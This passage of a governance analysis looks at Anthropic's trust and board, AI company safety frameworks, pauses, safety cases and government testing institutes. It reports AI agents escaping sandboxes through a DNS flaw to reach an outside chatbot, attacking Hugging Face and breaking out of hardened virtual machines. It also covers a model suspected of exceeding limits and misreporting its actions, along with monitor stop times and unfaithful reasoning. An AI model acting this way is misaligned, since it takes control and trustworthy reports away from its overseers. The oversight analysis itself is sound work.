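| One trust seat vacant, chief executive breaks ties | 3–3 | Release |
| One trust seat vacant, no tie-break | 3–3 | The motion to delay fails |

Even with a full board, the trust needs all four of its directors to support the delay. Each director must weigh the three interests personally and does not have to vote as the trustees wish. If each has an 80% chance of supporting the delay, independently of the others, the chance that all four will support it is only 41%. The trust could replace a director who disagreed, but the trustees would have to hear about the dispute and find a willing successor before the release date.

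Jay Kreps, one of the four directors chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. His departure left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Narasimhan had joined only on 14 April, so all four of the trust's seats were filled for less than seven weeks that year.

The certificate in force in October let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Amodei would probably have kept that power in a vote on a profitable model, even though his 240 million shares were worth about $18 billion at the midpoint of the price range in the prospectus. Under Delaware law, owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest when directors of a public benefit corporation balance its interests.

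Anthropic had to amend the certificate for the offering because the founders' and employees' shares were new. If the amended version keeps the tie-break, the chief executive still decides when a single vacancy leaves the board evenly split. Otherwise, the usual Delaware rule applies, and a motion needs a majority to pass.

A tied motion usually fails, so if the board splits evenly on a motion to delay a model, management can still release it. A simple way to strengthen the trust would be to require the board's approval before any major model is released. A tie would then block the release, so the trust's directors could stop it with three votes on a board of six, unless the chief executive could break the tie.

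In a real dispute, management might instead be the more cautious side. Amodei has called for limits on the pace of the whole industry, and the trust's directors are mostly experienced business executives. If management wanted to delay a release for safety reasons and the trust's four directors thought this too timid, a full board could vote 4–3 to go ahead. The trust's majority makes the board more cautious only if the trustees choose cautious directors.

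### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this might help preserve the company's mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Someone had to choose the first trustees, and the founders had a reason to pick people who shared their stated purpose. The founders' influence should fade as trustees leave and the others elect replacements. But trustees who elect their own successors can keep choosing people with the same outlook for decades. Publishing a shortlist and the reasons for each appointment would take little effort and would let outsiders judge whether this was happening.

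Mowshowitz instead complains that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The list of trustees supports this. Bernanke handled a financial crisis and Stubbs can follow a technical argument, but none of the four built a career on making AI systems safe. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, did build such a career, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

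For a trust whose main job is to appoint directors, good judgment of people and the nerve to stand up to a famous chief executive could matter more than having five AI researchers. But the trust needs at least one member who can tell whether a director is asking the right technical questions, and the empty fifth seat was an obvious place for one. The need is greater when the directors on the safety committee aren't AI researchers either.

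### Does anyone have to ask the board?

Frazier also said he had not seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's structure that release decisions go to the board. If management can release a model without a board vote, the trust's four directors may learn about a serious dispute only after it is over.

Most company boards don't approve individual products. A rule requiring Anthropic's board to do so could easily be limited to models clearly more capable than anything the company has released, which would mean perhaps a few votes a year. Without that limit, the board would spend its time on minor updates.

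Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as centring Anthropic's business plan on using AI to improve AI, which he calls "closing the loop". He also reads it as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A model could do this work inside the company for months without being released, so a rule that covers only releases would miss the kind of use that worries many safety researchers most. The trust's right to advance notice of transfers would not clearly cover it either.

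In its prospectus, Anthropic gives examples of putting safety ahead of sales. It offered Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cybersecurity, only to a limited group of users. It also chose not to build image and video generators, so that it could put its computing power into research and safety. The Mythos decision is decent evidence that management will restrict a valuable product. The decision about image and video generators is weaker evidence, because a company short of computing power might also skip them for commercial reasons. Neither example shows that the trust had any influence.

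The trust is not known to have overruled management on anything. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee says that committee has formally asked for two delays. The difference could mean that Anthropic's managers are more careful, that the trust settles disagreements in private, or that disagreements never reach it. A yearly count of objections by the trust or its directors, even without details, would help distinguish these explanations.

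### Investors, rivals and a vague purpose

The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a critic's argument that the trust and board are weak, opaque and open to investor influence. The critic also argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

The point about investors is less convincing since the offering. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares, and Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote, according to the prospectus. Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to buy more, which matters to a company that needs enormous amounts of computing power. Amazon and Google can also influence the company without votes because they supply much of that computing power.

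Competition is harder to dismiss, because the trust's directors can slow down only one company. Mowshowitz understands the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow the pace of AI on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A director who proposed a six-month pause would therefore be arguing against the company's stated strategy as well as its sales forecast.

The company's purpose would not settle that argument. Some directors could say that humanity benefits in the long term if Anthropic waits, others that it benefits if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones. Both are serious views, and no annual figure could show which was right. Profit appears in the accounts every three months, which gives it an advantage when a board has to balance it against a benefit it can't measure.

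Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. The warning is useful because investors who buy shares after reading it will find it harder to complain about a costly delay. It also protects the company from lawsuits, so it isn't a promise that such decisions will happen. The company could make its purpose easier to check by stating in advance which test results would stop a release, as its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, attempts to do.

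### The trust against the eight conditions

The table treats the trust and the four directors it elects as one overseer.

| Condition | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Partly met. The directors can question management, and the trust gets notice of some transfers. | Unproven. Nobody outside knows what the trustees see before a release. |
| Competence | Partly met. The trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety. | Weak. None of the trustees in October 2026 had made a career in it. |
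| Authority to stop | Indirect. Four directors can outvote the other three, but no explicit rule is known to send releases to them. | Untested. There is no known case of the trust overruling management. |
| Independence | Mostly met. Trustees have no financial stake and choose their successors. | Partly met. The founders helped choose the first trustees. |
| Durability | Partly met. Class T has no end date, but the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. | Untested in a conflict. The trust went without a board majority for months because of one vacancy. |
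| Reach over rivals | Not met. | Not met. |
| Accountability of the overseer | Weak. Trustees answer mainly to one another, though shareholders can sue the directors. | Weak. The trust agreement was still secret in early October 2026. |
| Ability to revise the rules | Partly met. The board can change company policy, but the trust cannot do so itself. | Unknown. No rule change is publicly credited to the trust. |

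## Safety frameworks written by AI companies

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee establish who may object to a dangerous model, but not which test results should count as a reason to object. AI companies try to settle that in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards or a halt. The advantage is that a company decides before it has a finished model, a release date and waiting customers.

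Most frameworks work in four steps:

1. The company names a capability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, a level of that capability at which its existing safeguards would no longer be enough.
3. It tests its models to see whether any has reached the threshold.
4. If one has, or if the company can't rule it out, the company adds stronger safeguards. If it has none ready, it stops.

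### One threshold in detail

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. One of its thresholds is for AI that can replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers. For now Anthropic tests for this only in AI research itself. It will consider the threshold crossed in either of these cases:

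- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the yearly gain. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their training methods 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace would mean making two normal years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. A gain of 27 times would be one and a half times the normal pace. Anthropic also compares the pace with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, so one unusually good year would not be enough.

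Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and run ambitious security projects. It also plans to publish the results in a report reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. These plans do not include a halt, although Anthropic says it can pause whenever it thinks it should.

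The policy has a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, which would require a developer to make a strong case that state-backed hackers, its own chief executive and the model itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic commits to meeting this standard only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting it too.

Testing is the weakest step. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the policy's change log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's own employees make those judgments, and the company wants to release the model.

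Anthropic may since have gone further. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that the company had activated part of its policy by the day it went public, but does not identify the threshold involved.

### From Anthropic's first policy to Seoul

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

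The idea spread quickly. That autumn the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended the same approach, including readiness to pause. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Later that month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider the risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise one that ignored them.

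### Changes in 2025 and 2026

At all three companies, insiders normally make the final decision on release. At OpenAI, a staff Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and Altman or someone he designates decides, though the board-level safety committee can hold a model back. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and the company describes its current governance commitments as similar. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 refers the decision to an internal governance body, which must find the safety case adequate before it can approve a release.

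Anthropic has revised its policy the most. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. The change may have reflected a realistic view of what any security team can do, but that is hard to distinguish from lowering the standard just before a launch.

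The February 2026 rewrite was much bigger. Anthropic gave up its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is nearly the same problem as in the 2013 race model, where the leading team loses if it alone promises total safety. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the commitment before any rival had forced it to choose between keeping it and staying in the race.

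Other changes made the policy stronger. The February version introduced public safety goals, which the company grades itself on, and detailed Risk Reports on its models. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. These are the trust's clearest known powers over safety work, though they apply to reports and not to model releases.

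OpenAI published the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion, such as mass political manipulation, from the list of capabilities it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company did this to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change.

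*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the framework's new attention to models that misbehave during internal use. But it pointed out that OpenAI had not specified how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, because such use can be risky even if the models are not released. But it too had warned, in an earlier version, that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers did something similar. All three companies have therefore left themselves room to relax their commitments if their rivals are less careful.

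### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter isolation and monitoring, while much of the rest waited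 for computers that met the new standard.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as a halt. A strict reader could argue that all Astra training should have stopped, while OpenAI could answer that the new controls were the safeguards the rule required. OpenAI makes that judgment itself under the framework. It's also unclear how much the framework contributed to the slowdown, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier and the company gave both events as reasons for slowing down.

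Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. She argued that a pause should last until the laboratory meets a safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but expected market pressure to affect how long it lasted. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the AI it monitors, so a rival with the same budget and no monitoring could run about a fifth more AI.

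Under OpenAI's new procedures, staff had 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. The rule was soon tested on 20 September, when an agent in training found a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's later disclosures, reports that monitoring software caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes after that, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

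Detection worked well, but stopping apparently took about five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also built a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

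In late September OpenAI also abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorised limits and report its own actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). This is the best public evidence that a company will give up a planned product for safety. Yet what seems to have been OpenAI's most expensive safety decision of the autumn was based on problems outside the three kinds of capability its framework tracks.

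### Safety cases

OpenAI has been moving toward safety cases, partly because a threshold can only cover a danger that someone has thought of. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, strong enough to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Bengio and colleagues wanted. In the earlier example of a model that switched off its logs, the company would have had to explain why 50 clean runs were enough.

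OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made safety cases part of the company's process. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

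In aviation, a separate authority judges this kind of evidence. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions and the board's committee oversees them, but both are part of the company, so OpenAI still judges its own evidence.

### Models used only inside a company

Most requirements in early frameworks applied to a model's release. That made sense when the main danger was a customer misusing a chatbot, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The models OpenAI's staff use can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. In one research project, OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem.

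Internal use can also affect the next model. Anthropic's policy warns that an AI system widely used inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe. Suppose a model with a hidden fault spends six months writing training code and running safety tests for its replacement. Even a careful review just before the replacement's release may then rely on evidence that the faulty model produced.

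OpenAI had a milder warning in the summer of 2026, when limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that none of the existing tests had caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring some access. Internal use exposed the problem before customers had the model, but the episode also shows that tests before internal use can't be the only protection.

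The companies have started to extend their safeguards to internal models. OpenAI now tests models before staff can use them outside the isolated research environment, and monitors everything its frontier models do at that stage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review process before internal deployment. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, applies to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.

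On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic deserves credit for this, particularly since its policy did not commit it to slow down alone. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). But if Anthropic keeps training and using new models internally, the gap between what it has and what the public can examine will grow despite the pause on releases.

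### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October, but outsiders can't confirm how badly it did in the tests without access to the model. A training pause is even harder to check, because a data centre that has stopped training one model looks much the same from the outside as one that hasn't.

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before acting. Fortune (2026) reported research by Anthropic and others showing that this text doesn't always reflect what the model is really doing. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company knew about the risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

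The most promising change is letting outside assessors work inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors like these could watch a training job and time how long it takes to stop after an order, which they could not do from a report alone.

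Outside reviewers still depend on the company's goodwill. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack reportedly got data from only one week, and OpenAI had fired a researcher a month earlier in a dispute that involved his contact with METR. Anthropic's arrangement, in which the trust approves the outside reviewers, is better in this respect because managers can't simply choose the friendliest ones. It would be better still if the reviewers had a legal right of access.

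### Do companies keep their promises?

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework. Twenty companies eventually signed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies that existed in 2025 and found that twelve companies had one, so about two-fifths of the signatories had not published a framework.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on a wider set of promises, the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. They wrote a detailed scoring guide for the commitments and based the scores on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

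These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it, and good public relations might earn a company a fairly high score. The White House commitments are also broader than the frameworks and rarely require a company to give anything up. No comparable study has tested whether companies stop when they cross their own thresholds, largely because few have announced crossing one.

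Companies' own admissions give a little information about how well they follow their frameworks. Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and found, among other lapses, that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may well allow better tests, as Anthropic argued, but a company that found the old deadline inconvenient would make the same change.

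### Rules that their author can change

One clear advantage of self-written rules is that companies can change them quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In one, it fixed an ambiguous definition of faster AI progress that it had published 37 days earlier, because readers had pointed out the problem. When OpenAI's agents escaped, most of its framework still dated from 2023, but the company could begin rewriting it at once. A legislature might need years to rewrite such rules, and by then their tests could be useless.

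A company that can change its rules quickly can also remove one just before it becomes burdensome. Anthropic's defenders can reply that an honest, weaker promise is better than a strong one the company would break under pressure. This is partly right, because a false promise might persuade governments that they need not act. But a rule that lasts only until it conflicts with the company's plans gives the public little protection.

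Companies could still make most changes to their frameworks quickly while giving up some of their freedom to weaken them. A change that tightens a rule could take effect at once, while one that loosens it could wait 90 days or need the approval of an outside body. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have corrected its definition in April 2026, but it would have needed outside approval to narrow its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

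### The frameworks against the eight conditions

The table treats the three companies' frameworks together and notes where one differs.

| Condition | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Partly met. Staff test unreleased models, and coverage of internal use is growing. | Partly met. Outside assessors have begun work at OpenAI, by invitation. |
| Competence | Met. The people who run the tests know the models best. | Mixed. Internal use at OpenAI revealed failures that its tests had missed. |
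| Authority to stop | Partly met. OpenAI's rules include a halt, but Anthropic's plan for automated research does not. | Partly met. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model, and Anthropic paused general releases. |
| Independence | Not met. Each company writes the rules and normally makes the final decision. | Weak. Anthropic's trust can approve outside reviewers, but they review reports. |
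| Durability | Weak. A company can change its framework without permission from outside. | Weak. Anthropic dropped its central commitment after less than two and a half years. |
| Reach over rivals | Not met. All three companies have made some commitments depend on what rivals do. | Not met. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no published framework in METR's count. |
| Accountability of the overseer | Partly met. The companies publish their policies and some of their reasoning. | Weak. Outsiders can criticise a decision but can't appeal against it. |
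| Ability to revise the rules | Met. | Met, in both directions. Companies have used it to add safeguards and to remove them. |

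## Government testing institutes and the AI summits

The assessors who began work inside OpenAI in November 2026 were from private groups and came at OpenAI's invitation. Governments started hiring their own testers in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Britain moved first and built a strong team to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but the team still has no right to access them.

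### Britain's institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models and soon chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

Hogarth had to recruit people who could earn far more at AI companies. Early hires included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The institute had about 30 technical staff in spring 2024 and more than 100 by 2025. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American equivalent's $10 million budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute costs roughly $80 million a year.

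The institute is a directorate of the science ministry. No law established it, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament. Companies give it access to models before release under voluntary agreements like the one with Google DeepMind. Its staff check whether a model can help someone hack a network or make a biological weapon, and they try to get around its safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Testers in several other countries use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations.

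One of the AI Security Institute's largest published evaluations, run with university researchers, measured how far chatbots could shift people's political views. It appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 factual claims the models made.

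Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than a model's size or whether it tailored its argument to the person. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

This is useful work for a public body to do, because OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its safety framework eight months earlier. It also suggests that monitoring only the largest models would miss part of the problem. But the participants had agreed to take part in a conversation, and most people can close a chatbot that lectures them about politics.

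### What happens when testers find a danger

The institute can tell the company, warn ministers, and publish. It cannot order anyone to do anything.

In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Both found that they could routinely get around the safeguards in the version they tested. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later. The release wasn't necessarily reckless, since other companies' models had the same weakness and this one was much less capable than the models of 2026. But the decision was Anthropic's alone, as it would have been for a far more dangerous model.

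A company that refuses access faces no fine or court order. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute relies on the laboratories' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation.

In September 2026 the institute lost access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly because the White House had asked both companies to keep them from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. US officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

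That is a reasonable worry about a model that can find security holes, but British hospitals and banks have those holes too. The administration dropped the request after 17 days, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By then the public had been using the three models for more than two weeks. British testers could have examined the public versions like anyone else, but too late to affect the launch.

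Models that companies never sell are even harder for the institutes to access. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to run first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them.

The institute found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So if testers find a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model, defenders may have about half a year before a similar ability is free to download. That makes an early warning valuable even if the tester has no power over the developer.

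### The American order and the American institute

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, for the first time, required American companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. It applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, their measures to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release a model.

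Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and manages 40% of that in practice. A company would need to run 25,000 of them for nearly four months to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was about five times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

The reporting threshold would have needed regular updating. At the rate of efficiency gains that Bengio and colleagues estimated, two years after a model reached the threshold, a developer could build an equally capable one with 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations and would not have to report it.

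Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents demand information from industry. This meant he did not need a vote in Congress, but the next president could also cancel the duty without one. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than 15 months, and the Commerce Department had not finished its rule for regular reports.

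The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and resist burdensome regulation abroad.

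The compulsory rule therefore ended in a day, while the voluntary institute survived, probably in part because it cost little and the companies wanted it. ABC News reports that OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. An overseer is more likely to survive if the companies it oversees like it, though perhaps because it requires so little of them.

In 2026 the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI and renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes the change in terminology. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (TechNews, 2026). The head of the parent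 agency has been filling in. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

### The White House takes over

While the center struggled, the White House became more involved in model releases. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

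In practice the White House had more influence than the order gave it. The administration asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, and by July it was deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

If CNBC's sources were right, the US government had gained something close to the power to hold back a model, but without a law, a published standard or a way to appeal. The companies had good reasons to cooperate, since the government is a large customer and controls chip exports. A future president could use the same influence to speed up a release, or to punish a company for criticising the government.

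The center was also moving closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the center's senior officials would transfer to the White House. ABC News reported in November that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hoped this would bring the center more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. Because the reports were no longer public, outsiders would have trouble noticing if they did.

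### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The two institutes were also supposed to become part of an international system. Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more followed.

| Summit | Main results |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm. They backed a scientific report on AI risks, and several governments and companies agreed on testing before release. |
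| Seoul, May 2024 | Companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Ten countries and the EU agreed that their institutes would work together. |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The US and Britain did not. |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | The hosts concentrated on access to AI and its use in economic development. |

No summit produced a binding rule. Their agenda also widened, from safety at Bletchley Park to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Poorer countries had a fair case for the change, because many of them saw little of AI's benefits and had no frontier developers to regulate. But the broader agenda left less time to discuss who could stop a dangerous project.

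The International AI Safety Report may be the summits' most useful product. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Like the reports of the UN's climate panel, it gave governments a shared account of the evidence. It made no recommendations.

The network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU, but not China, as members. For a trial of joint testing, the members chose Llama 3.1, a large Meta model that anyone could download. This let them compare methods without sharing a company's secrets, which would be the hard part of testing an unreleased model together. In December 2025 they removed "safety" from the network's name.

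The United Nations includes almost every country, but it has given its new AI bodies little power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and the dialogue is a forum for governments and others. Neither covers military AI. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, so the panel's findings may carry less weight there, where most of the leading developers are based.

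### Which international jobs remain undone

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, offer a checklist for judging all this. They identified eight functions that international bodies might perform, and grouped them into four possible institutions:

- a commission to establish what scientists agree on
- a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps check compliance, partly modelled on the nuclear and aviation agencies
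- a public-private partnership to develop advanced AI and spread access to it
- a joint project for safety research

| Function | Who performed it by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety research | National institutes, with some cooperation. There is no joint laboratory on the scale proposed. |
| Consensus on opportunities and risks | Bengio's report and the UN panel |
| Developing frontier AI jointly | Nobody |
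| Spreading access to frontier AI | Scattered programmes, but no dedicated international body |
| Safety standards | Technical standards organisations, with the network working on shared test methods |
| Help with applying standards | The institutes, informally |
| Monitoring compliance | Nobody |
| Controlling inputs such as chips | The US and a few allies, through export controls |

Governments have done best at the functions that require nobody to give anything up. There is no international monitoring body, and governments have not yet agreed on rules for one to monitor. Chip controls are enforced, but the countries that run them use them mainly to hold back China, while a shared system would also have to restrain its own members.

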